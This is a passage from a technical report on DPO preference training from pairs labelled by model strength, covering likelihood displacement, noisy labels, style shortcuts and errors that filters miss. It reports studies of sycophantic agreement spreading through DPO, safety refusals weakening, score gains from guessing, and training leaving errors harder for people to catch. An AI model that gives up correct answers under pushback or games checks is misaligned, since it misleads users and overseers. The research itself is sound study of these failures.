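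The prompts, about 265,000 in total, came from the preference dataset used to train the finished Tülu 3 model. That dataset contains responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters, which GPT-4o scored for about $10,000. The table compares this dataset with three unchecked datasets. PopQA tests recall of facts, DROP tests answering questions about a supplied passage, and the last column gives the average score across 11 benchmarks.

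| Training pairs | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | PopQA | DROP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 71.3 | 46.8 | 29.6 | 61.2 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 81.5 | 75.0 | 54.2 | 30.3 | 60.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 79.8 | 72.5 | 52.1 | 29.9 | 61.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 83.4 | 78.6 | 57.7 | 31.7 | 62.0 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 dataset | 84.2 | 80.4 | 56.1 | 30.3 | 62.5 | 63.0 |

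The best unchecked dataset matched the more compute-intensive one, with about 6% of the computation for generating responses. It raised scores on arithmetic, instruction following and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by at least seven points each, but improved recall of facts by only two points and finding answers in a passage by less than one.

A simpler experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how far DPO can overshoot. Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. The pairs favoured more headings but didn't indicate how many were enough. SFT on the three-heading responses instead lowered the average to 4.4, and DPO on pairs with three headings in both responses left it almost unchanged, at 6.1.

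### Why two weak models can improve a stronger one

Pan and colleagues derive a formula that helps to explain these results. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two sources, with probabilities $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

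This has the same form as the optimal model in the first section, with the logarithm of $\pi_c/\pi_r$ in place of the reward. A response becomes more likely if the chosen source generates it more often than the rejected source does, even if both generate it rarely.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one right and one wrong. The student is right 70% of the time, the stronger source 60% and the weaker source 40%. The right answer is then preferred in 36% of pairs, the wrong answer in 16%, and the two answers are the same in the rest. With beta at 1, DPO multiplies the student's odds of being right by 36/16, or 2.25. This raises its accuracy from 70% to 84%, well above both sources.

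A real model also has to generalise from one question to others. Geng and colleagues prove that this can work in logistic regression, a simpler model that sorts inputs into two classes. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the ideal one. The cosine of this angle, $\alpha$, is higher for more accurate models. Training the student to prefer the stronger teacher's labels over the weaker teacher's moves it, on average, along the difference between the two teachers' directions. The part of this step that points towards the ideal is proportional to $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, where $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the values for the chosen and rejected teachers. This difference is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate, even if both are poor.

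The rest of the step comes from the teachers' errors. Training can improve the student if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle > 0$$

where $\alpha_0$ belongs to the student and each $e$ is the part of a model's direction at right angles to the ideal, which represents its errors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, randomly chosen errors are nearly at right angles to each other, so the second term is small. For example, if the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers will improve it once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Training also has to stop in time, before the student picks up too many of the teachers' errors.

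Language models' errors are not random, though. The second term does harm when the student shares more errors with the stronger teacher than with the weaker one. For example, a 3-billion-parameter model might have learned a misconception that a 1-billion-parameter model has not. This may happen more often with false beliefs than with arithmetic slips.

### Strength-labelled pairs in Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, adopted the method within months. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter chat model. Model strength determines the labels in 125,000 pairs, where Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 acted as a judge and picked the better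 and worse responses from a pool of 23 models. The last 10,000 pairs are conversations with several turns.

The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, was also trained on pairs with one response from Qwen3 32B and one from Qwen3 0.6B. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the model's scores after SFT, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

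| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval (checkable constraints) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |

DPO improved results on hard mathematics and programming but slightly lowered the score for following checkable constraints, and the 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Reinforcement learning then raised the score above its level before DPO. Not every small model gets that last stage, and *Olmo 3* notes that SmolLM's developers, who also build an open model family, stopped after SFT and DPO.

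The rise in PopQA is far larger than the benchmark's usual variation of about 0.2 points between runs. DPO may have made knowledge the model already had easier to retrieve. But if a benchmark counts only correct answers, a model can also raise its score by guessing on questions it used to decline to answer. That would be a worse result for a developer trying to reduce hallucination.

The same pairs don't suit every model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using the reasoning pairs on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. At first, DPO left the model less accurate than SFT had. The developers then switched off two mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the parts, and DPO improved the responses without harming reasoning. An ordinary model trained with the same recipe didn't have this problem.

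### Bad habits of the stronger model

The formula above applies to harmful differences between the two sources as well as useful ones. Blank and colleagues found a harmful example, sycophantic agreement, which here means giving up a correct answer when the user objects. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and followed each answer with objections such as "Are you sure?" The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

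Most of the increase came from the strength-labelled pairs. Training on those alone gave a rate of 35%, while the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half the increase of the full dataset. Qwen3 32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and DPO transferred this difference to the student. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reduced the rate to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate.

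A filter that reads one response at a time can't find this problem. Only 11 pairs in the dataset had a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model wrongly giving in. Blank and colleagues also used the student's internal activations to score how strongly each pair pushed it towards sycophancy, but removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs did not make it less sycophantic. Using more models did help. The original Tülu 3 8B, trained on judged responses from a large pool of models, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO, but its sycophancy rate more than doubled when the researchers replaced those responses with ones from Qwen3 32B (chosen) and Qwen3 0.6B (rejected).

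Differences in style can cause trouble too. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how well one irrelevant feature, such as the use of bullet points, predicts the label. If the stronger model's responses have the feature with probability $p_c$ and the weaker model's with probability $p_r$, a guess based on this feature alone is right with probability

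$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the weaker one in 30%, you can identify the stronger model's response 75% of the time by picking the one with bullet points, and picking at random when both or neither have them. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. With more models in the pool, one that often uses bullet points will write some of the chosen responses and some of the rejected ones, so the differences in formatting tend to cancel. They don't cancel completely if better models generally use more bullet points.

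To measure the effect, Curci and colleagues took a dataset with responses from many models, ranked by an LLM judge, and replaced the responses with those of Qwen3 4B (chosen) and Qwen3 0.6B (rejected). They trained six students with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on each version. Averaging their published results gives these changes in score:

| Benchmark | Many models and a judge | One pair of models |
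|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +8.8 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.6 | −1.3 |
| GSM8K | +1.8 | +1.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| All seven benchmarks | +2.2 | −0.4 |

The single model pair lost most on instruction following and programming, and little on arithmetic or truthfulness. Its labels were also suspiciously easy to predict, since the chosen response was the longer one in 82% of preference pairs. For two other model pairs, a simple classifier given only the formatting of answers to GSM8K problems reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 1.00, where 1.00 means it separated chosen from rejected responses perfectly.

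The researchers then tested how much variety helps by using nine models, sorted into three tiers by benchmark score, without a judge. IFEval scores rose by an average of 6.6 points across four students, compared with 1.5 for single pairs and 9.5 for the judged dataset. TruthfulQA scores hardly changed with either unjudged method but rose by one point with the judged dataset. Variety therefore closed much of the gap to the judged dataset on IFEval, but not on TruthfulQA.

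These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who also trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model. Their single pair raised its average score from 50.0 to 55.0, about the same as the judged data did. For a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, Curci and colleagues got an average gain of 4.8 points from judged data and none from five single pairs. The studies used different generators and students. In the best dataset from the earlier study, chosen responses were slightly shorter than rejected ones on average, so the student couldn't succeed just by writing more. Length can't fully explain the conflict, because the Olmo 2 generators in the later study produced chosen and rejected responses of almost equal length and still did badly.

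A developer can run a similar classifier before training. If length and formatting alone are enough to pick out the chosen responses, DPO can probably learn the same shortcut.

### Gaps between models and gaps within pairs

A stronger model doesn't always write the better response. GPT-4o agreed with only 80.5% of the size-based labels in the Qwen2.5 3B and 1.5B dataset. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the gap between two models' abilities from the gap in quality within each pair. It studies both by training Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems.

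They kept a 3-billion-parameter model as the source of rejected responses and used stronger and stronger models for the chosen ones. Scores in mathematics barely changed, perhaps because the student was already good at it. Scores in science and programming, which the training data didn't cover, kept rising.

They also tested whether the chosen answer has to be right. Another model, Nemotron-4B, supplied right and wrong solutions to the same 3,500 problems, and the researchers paired them in all four combinations. The student scored about 71.1% in mathematics before this training. Choosing right solutions over wrong ones gave the best result, 73.0%, and choosing wrong solutions over other wrong ones gave the worst, 71.9%. Even choosing wrong solutions over right ones did not make the student worse. The training signal seems to come largely from the reasoning in the solutions, although differences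 of a point or so could partly be noise.

An LLM judge then scored each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities. One, "factuality", was whether the solution used the values and conditions given in the problem instead of inventing its own, which is close to what this report calls faithfulness. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in any one quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500. Selecting pairs by whether each step followed from the last was the most reliable.

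Measuring the gap within each pair is a kind of filtering, like requiring a minimum difference in the number of constraints met. It saved training time here but required running a 120-billion-parameter judge five times on every solution.

### How good the chosen response has to be

Pan and colleagues used the same student as Geng and colleagues, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that the quality of the chosen response matters most and limits what DPO can achieve. They had a reward model sort five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into tiers from best to worst, then trained the student on different combinations of tiers.

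| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 12.7 | 46.8 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 | 76.0 | 79.0 |

Improving the chosen responses also widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses, so a further experiment tested the two effects separately. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval, whereas widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

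Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They found that a wider gap helped only up to about 0.55 on a five-point quality scale. The two studies therefore agree that a very wide gap is unnecessary, but disagree about the value of chosen responses that are better than the student's own. Geng and colleagues found that these added little to the student's average score on 11 benchmarks. Training the student to prefer the 72B model's responses to those of the 14B or 32B model even made it worse.

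Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. In the table above, raising the quality of the chosen responses from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval and 6.1 on TruthfulQA, but only about one point each on IFEval and GSM8K. An average dominated by reasoning, knowledge and programming tests would hide much of that gain. The choice of tests can't explain all of the disagreement, because the Qwen2.5 3B responses also led to a higher AlpacaEval score (36.1) than the stronger Tülu 3 dataset (32.8).

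Calling the chosen responses a ceiling is too strong in any case. The student with 81 bold headings went far beyond its chosen responses. The formula that Pan and colleagues derive allows this, because it makes the chosen source the limit only in special cases, such as when beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model.

### When to filter the chosen side anyway

For reasoning, checking the chosen responses seems to add little. Unchecked pairs raised GSM8K scores by up to seven points in one study, and even pairs with wrong chosen answers did no harm in another. Results on instruction following are mixed. Tülu gained up to seven points, the six smaller students gained nothing on average, and Olmo 3 got slightly worse. Code can test many constraints with very little compute, so there is little reason to rely on model strength for them.

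The clearest argument for checking is that it can improve truthfulness. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset without changing the responses. The student's average over all benchmarks fell slightly, from 63.4 to 62.9, but its TruthfulQA score rose from 57.7 to 62.4. Its PopQA score stayed about the same. Better labels seem to have helped the student avoid false answers without giving it new facts.

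None of these studies measured hallucination in summaries or other text written from a source, so it is unknown whether strength-labelled pairs would make a small model more faithful to a document. The closest test is DROP, where no dataset changed the score by more than 1.3 points.

Suppose a stronger model hallucinates in 20% of its summaries. A weaker model might hallucinate in 40%, because it makes more mistakes, or in only 10%, because it writes short summaries with little room for error. The second case is plausible because Geng and colleagues read some of their pairs and found that the larger model often gave more detail on questions about facts. The next table shows which summary would be the chosen one when only one of the two contains a hallucination. The filtered columns apply the filter from the section on hallucinations to the chosen side only. That filter catches 80% of hallucinated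 outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of clean ones.

| Weaker model hallucinates | Unfiltered: clean preferred | Unfiltered: hallucinated preferred | Filtered: clean preferred | Filtered: hallucinated preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 12% | 38% | 3% |
| 10% | 8% | 18% | 9% | 5% |

In the first case, the unfiltered pairs already train the student to hallucinate less, and filtering reduces the noise in them. In the second, the unfiltered pairs would train the student to hallucinate more, and filtering the chosen responses reverses that. A person or a reliable judge can find out which case applies by checking a few hundred responses from each model for hallucinations. If the stronger model doesn't hallucinate clearly less often than the weaker one, the chosen responses need a filter.

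Filtering also matters if the developer runs SFT on the chosen responses before DPO, because SFT would teach the student to reproduce any hallucinations in them.

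## How DPO training goes wrong on filtered pairs

A falling DPO loss shows only that the model separates chosen from rejected responses better than the reference model does. The loss can fall while the chosen responses become less likely, while the model fits wrong labels, or while it learns to tell responses apart by length. If training and testing use the same filter, the test can miss errors that the filter lets through.

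### The chosen response can become less likely

In the first section's example, the chosen response started with a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one with −47. Suppose training takes them to −45 and −60. The log-ratios are then −3 and −13, so with a beta of 0.1 the margin is 0.1 × (−3 + 13) = 1.0 and the loss is 0.313. This is lower than the loss of 0.474 in the first section, but the chosen response has become about 20 times less likely.

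DPO training can lower the probability of the chosen response, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Because probabilities sum to one, other responses must gain what the chosen one loses. The displacement is benign if those responses are just as good, such as rephrasings of the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

DPO can make the preferred answer less likely, even when training uses a single prompt and one-word answers. Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer one word over another when asked whether they agreed with a statement. Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, while "No" and "Never" gained.

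To pick the next word, a model computes a vector from the text so far and compares it with a vector for each word. Closer matches get higher probabilities. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two words are similar, the subtraction cancels what they have in common, and the remainder may point towards a third word.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers: "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" is (1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (0.5, −1). One step in that direction changes the score of "Yes" by +0.5, "No" by −0.5 and "Never" by −1.75. If these are the only three words, the probabilities change as follows:

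| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 85% | 75% |
| Never (rejected) | 5% | 1% |
| Yes | 10% | 24% |

The loss falls because "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", but the model is now more likely to give the opposite answer. In real training, the words' own vectors also change, which helps the chosen word somewhat.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the CHES score. If $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the vectors that the model computes at each position of the chosen and rejected responses, then

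$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

In one experiment, models were trained with DPO on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, and the groups differed in score. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost, while in the lowest-scoring groups they gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the drop, so a pair isn't necessarily risky just because its two responses share most of their words.

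When the researchers trained models to refuse dangerous requests, displacement made the models refuse less often. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge model selected refusals over other responses. But the models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals and a reward model picked the winner. After DPO, Gemma 2B's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

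### Pushing down responses that are already unlikely

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a second cause of displacement, the squeezing effect. When training lowers one token's probability, the other tokens gain probability unequally, because each one's score rises in proportion to its current probability.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one. After one large step, the probabilities are 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%. The most likely token has gained probability, and the middle two have lost it even though training didn't push them down directly. Where both responses have the same preceding text, the push towards the chosen token offsets this effect. But most of a separately sampled rejected response follows text that the chosen response doesn't contain.

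Mouiche and Bahi (2026, *Gradient-Gated DPO*) measured the effect on Pythia 410M using the log-probabilities of chosen and unrelated responses. They also tested three changes to the loss. IPO aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, Cal-DPO pulls each response's implicit reward towards a target, and their own method, Gate-DPO, reduces the influence of a rejected response once its tokens have become unlikely.

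| Loss | Growth in log-probability gap | Change in chosen | Change in unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

DPO produced the widest gap between chosen and rejected responses and the worst side effects. Evidence that Gate-DPO also produces better text is limited. LLM judges preferred its outputs in 52% to 69% of comparisons, and the comparisons used only 30 prompts.

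DPO can raise the probability of chosen responses when a filter selects them. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports an argument that DPO inevitably lowers this probability, because the chosen response's average log-ratio is the negative of a KL divergence and so can't be above zero. That limit applies to the average over responses drawn at random from the reference model. A filter doesn't select at random, so the responses that pass can become more likely while those that fail become less likely. Mouiche and Bahi also found a case where chosen responses became more likely under ordinary DPO, with LLaMA 7B on UltraFeedback.

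### DPO-Positive and other remedies for displacement

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r) - \lambda \max(0, -\rho(y_c))]\big)$$

In the example above, the chosen response's log-ratio is −3. With $\lambda$ at 5, the penalty is 15, so the expression inside $\sigma$ falls from 1.0 to −0.5 and the loss rises from 0.313 to 0.974. The rejected response's log-probability would have to fall by 18 in total, instead of 13, to bring the loss back to its starting value of 0.693. It is much easier to lower the loss by making the chosen response more likely again.

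A more common remedy is to add an SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, this prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. A pipeline with checks can get some of the same benefit without CHES by only pairing a response that passes with one that fails.

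These remedies can cost quality on ordinary chat. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.7 |
| DPO | 9.4 |
| DPO-Positive | 4.5 |
| Cal-DPO | 4.6 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 4.3 |
| DPO on the 90% of pairs selected by CHES | 8.1 |
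| DPO on the 50% of pairs selected by CHES | 6.2 |

All the remedies did worse than plain DPO. Pang, Zhu and colleagues reported this while presenting a rival method, which scored 14.4, but the result is plausible because a chat request has many good answers, so displacement there is often benign.

When few answers are right, the displaced probability is more likely to go to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this as a reason why DPO often harms performance in mathematics. In tests by Pang, Zhu and colleagues, DPO lowered Mistral 7B's GSM8K score from 38.5 to 30.5 but raised Llama 3 8B's from 47.5 to 52.5. A description with exact figures also has few right answers, so if DPO makes both "24 rooms" and "12 rooms" less likely, some other number may take their place.

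Keeping the chosen responses likely doesn't protect all of the model's other abilities. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5 4B on questions about company filings, with an SFT term and log-probabilities averaged per token. The chosen responses stayed about as likely as before, and over 96% of the margin came from making the rejected ones less likely. Accuracy barely changed on extracting details from filings and fell by 3.5 points on writing JSON commands, but it fell by 30 points on sorting requests into five categories, a task absent from the preference pairs. Yuan didn't train a model without the SFT term, so the term's contribution is unknown.

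A developer should therefore plot the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately during training. The loss and the margin don't show displacement, because both depend only on the difference between these log-probabilities.

### Wrong labels limit the margin

Suppose that a share $e$ of the pairs have reversed labels and the model can't tell which ones. If $m$ is the margin in favour of the response that is really better, correct pairs contribute $-\log\sigma(m)$ to the loss and reversed pairs contribute $-\log\sigma(-m)$. The average is

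$$L(m) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m)$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(m) - (1-e)$, which is zero when

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

| Reversed labels | Best margin | Average loss at that margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 1.1 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |

When 10% of the pairs are mislabeled, the margin that minimizes the DPO loss drops from infinity to 2.2, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model orders differently from their labels. At a margin of 2.2, each mislabeled pair has a weight of 0.9 and each correctly labeled pair has a weight of 0.1, so the mislabeled 10% exactly balance the other 90%.

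*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO step makes a response more likely only if its true chance of winning a comparison is higher than the chance the model implies. A good response can therefore lose probability because the model's implied chance is already too high.

The calculation also assumes that the model can't memorise individual pairs. After several passes over the same data it can, and it then learns the wrong labels too. If a person has estimated $e$ from a sample, a training loss well below the figure in the table is a warning sign of memorisation.

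Ties have no correct label. If the model can distinguish ties from other pairs, the best margin for a tie is zero and the pair provides no information about quality. If it can't, each tie counts as half a reversed pair. The filter in the section on hallucinations produced 71% correct pairs, 2% reversed and 27% tied. Without the ties, the best margin would be 3.6. Counting each tie as half a reversed pair raises the effective share of reversed labels to about 16% and lowers the best margin to 1.7.

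This treats the labels of ties as random. But a filter, like a faulty verification function, often makes the same mistake every time, and the model can then learn that mistake.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues tested ties with 2,000 pairs whose responses had identical ratings. Llama 3 8B's win rate fell from 3.7 to 2.7 when both responses were good and to 2.9 when both were poor. Mistral 7B's rose from 2.4 to 4.2 with good pairs and to 3.3 with poor ones. These small changes suggest that ties mostly waste computation, but the refusal experiment shows that they can also do serious harm.

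Some losses, such as conservative DPO, allow for noise. Conservative DPO applies the formula for $L(m)$ above to every pair, using the developer's estimate of $e$. It is Gallego's rDPO loss with the same weight for every pair. A single value of $e$ fits filtered data only roughly, because a check makes far more mistakes on some prompts than on others. Dropping pairs on which two different checks disagree addresses the noise itself.

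### The model learns any difference between the two sides

At the first training step, every pair has the same weight, so the update is an average over all pairs. Any feature that is more common on one side of the pairs affects this average, even if it is unrelated to quality, as with the bullet points in the previous section.

Yamamoto and Kawahara studied a case where the chosen and rejected responses differed in style in almost every pair but in correctness in only a minority. They had trained Llama 3 8B on synthetic texts about 265 stories and wanted DPO to make it answer questions about the stories more accurately from memory. The chosen responses were reference answers, and the rejected ones were the model's own, most of which were correct. In one pair, both responses give the same correct answer about a character's reaction to the Chrysler Building, one in 76 words and the other in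 116. The rejected response was longer in at least 98% of pairs.

Their method, style-debiased DPO, has an LLM judge decide whether each rejected answer is factually wrong. If it is, the pair trains the model as usual. If the rejected answer is right, the method swaps the two responses and multiplies the pair's loss by a weight $w$. Suppose that a share $p$ of $N$ pairs have a wrong rejected answer, and that the difference in style is the same in every pair. The ordinary pairs then push the model towards the reference style with a total strength of $Np$, and the swapped pairs push it away with $wN(1-p)$. The two cancel if

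$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ was about one third, so $w$ was one half. At the start of training, only the difference in facts remains. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the stories at each run's best checkpoint. Rows that don't specify a learning rate use the best one tested.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 56.2% |
| DPO, original paper's learning rate | 52.8% |
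| DPO, best learning rate | 56.5% |
| DPO without the correct rejected answers | 56.8% |
| SamPO | 57.3% |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% |

Removing rejected answers that were actually correct was not enough, because the remaining pairs still differed in style. SamPO computes the margin from equal numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected answers, which removes the effect of length but not of other style differences. The gain from style-debiased DPO is modest compared with the variation between runs. Three runs averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

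A second test gave clearer results. Models answered questions about facts that change over time, such as which football team a player belonged to in a given year. GPT-5-mini graded the answers.

| Model | Rejected answers that were wrong | Before DPO | DPO | Style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 73% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

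DPO did the most damage where the fewest rejected answers were wrong. Gemma, which more often gave wrong answers, lost only one point.

All the reference answers about the stories ended in the same way, and the swapped pairs taught the model to avoid that ending. In early runs, the model lost the ability to stop and repeated sentences up to the length limit. Yamamoto and Kawahara then left the end-of-response token out of the margin, but 14% of answers about the stories still ran to the limit by the end of training. The cancellation also depends on the style difference being similar in every pair, which is less likely when the responses come from many models.

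Yuan's pairs mixed differences in style with differences in facts. In about two thirds of them, the chosen response was a detailed analysis of around 200 words, and the rejected one was a version cut to under half that length, with the numbers, dates and section references removed. A model could learn from such pairs to include figures, or just to write at length. Performance suffered most on the sorting task, which requires only a label. That would fit a model that had learned to write at length, but Yuan didn't measure the effect of style separately.

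A change of style can also look like a loss of ability. Partway through Yuan's training, measured accuracy on the extraction task fell to 62% because the model had started writing "1" where the test expected "Item 1". When the test accepted both forms, accuracy was 99%.

The simplest remedy is to take both responses from the same model and balance any features that still differ between chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen response is longer in 700 of 1,000 pairs, discarding 400 of those leaves 300 pairs in each direction. This removes most of the reward for length and, unlike a length limit, keeps some pairs whose lengths differ greatly. It discards 40% of the data in this example, so it suits pipelines that can generate more.

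### Errors that the check misses

A model trained on filtered pairs learns what the filter accepts. Suppose the filter for Hotel Alder uses only the string checks, and the student writes description A 60% of the time, B 20% and C 20%. A is correct, B swaps the numbers of rooms and parking spaces, and C mentions the Belfry. The filter passes A and B and fails C. If DPO eliminates C, and A and B grow in proportion, the student will write A 75% of the time and B 25%.

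The share of outputs that fail the filter has dropped from 20% to zero, but the true error rate has only fallen from 40% to 25%, and swapped numbers have become more common. The filter caught half of all errors before training and now catches none. Developers therefore can't use an error rate measured before training to judge how reliable the filter is afterwards.

Responses can also pass the filter by leaving out facts. "Hotel Alder has plenty of rooms and parking" contains no figures for a number search to check. Suppose half of the student's descriptions are vague like this, and a fifth of the other half contain wrong figures. Only the descriptions with wrong figures, 10% of the total, fail the search. Every rejected response then contains figures, while 56% of the passing ones do not, so the pairs train the student to leave figures out. Requiring every field of the record to appear would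 prevent this. For summaries, which have no list of required fields, a developer can score completeness separately, as Lakara and colleagues did in their evaluation of TrueBrief.

*Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a student report by Zhang, describes an earlier project in which Llama 3 8B revised its own answers to harmful requests and was trained on the revisions. A judge then picked the less harmful of two responses for DPO. After training, attacks on the model succeeded 42% of the time, down from 71%, but the model had begun to repeat friendly closing lines and emojis until it ran out of space. Many of the revisions contained repeated emojis, and the judge ignored repetition because it was choosing for harmlessness. If both responses in a pair have the same fault, DPO gets no signal against it.

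Zhang had GPT-4o-mini remove the repetition from the revisions and from both responses in each pair, then trained again. The margin grew steadily, which Zhang takes as a sign that the new model is stable. But the margin can also grow when any of the failures in this section occurs, and Zhang reports no test of the new model's outputs.

The best evidence that the remaining errors become harder to find comes from reinforcement learning on models that answer questions about images, so it may not carry over to DPO on text. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave 65 volunteers 20 seconds per statement to judge whether it matched a picture. The paper calls a false statement obvious if at least 80% of people judged it correctly, and elusive if at most 40% did, or if 60% did but took a long time. For example, calling a cloudy sky clear is an obvious error, and calling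 a boat wooden is an elusive one if the picture doesn't show what the boat is made of.

The researchers then trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to answer correctly. For the largest, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B, ten people also looked for errors in descriptions the model wrote before and after training. The researchers had selected 100 faulty sentences from each version.

| Training | Accuracy on obvious cases | Accuracy on elusive cases | Faulty sentences that people caught |
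|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 33% | 70% |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 81% | 57% | 60% |
| Larger penalties on elusive cases | 82% | 65% | 77% |

Training for correct answers made the model more accurate on both kinds of case, but people caught fewer of the remaining errors. If training removes the easy errors first, the ones left are harder to spot, so this can happen even when the model isn't hiding anything.

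Penalising wrong answers more heavily on elusive cases reversed the effect. A DPO pipeline could do something similar by including more pairs whose rejected response contains an error that the filter often misses. Deliberately inserting errors is a good way to make these pairs. Testing the trained model also requires either a check that wasn't used to choose the pairs or a person to read a fresh sample of outputs that passed the filter.

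### Are small models more vulnerable?

All these experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters, so these failures do occur in small models. The experiments do not show that any of them affects small models more than large ones.

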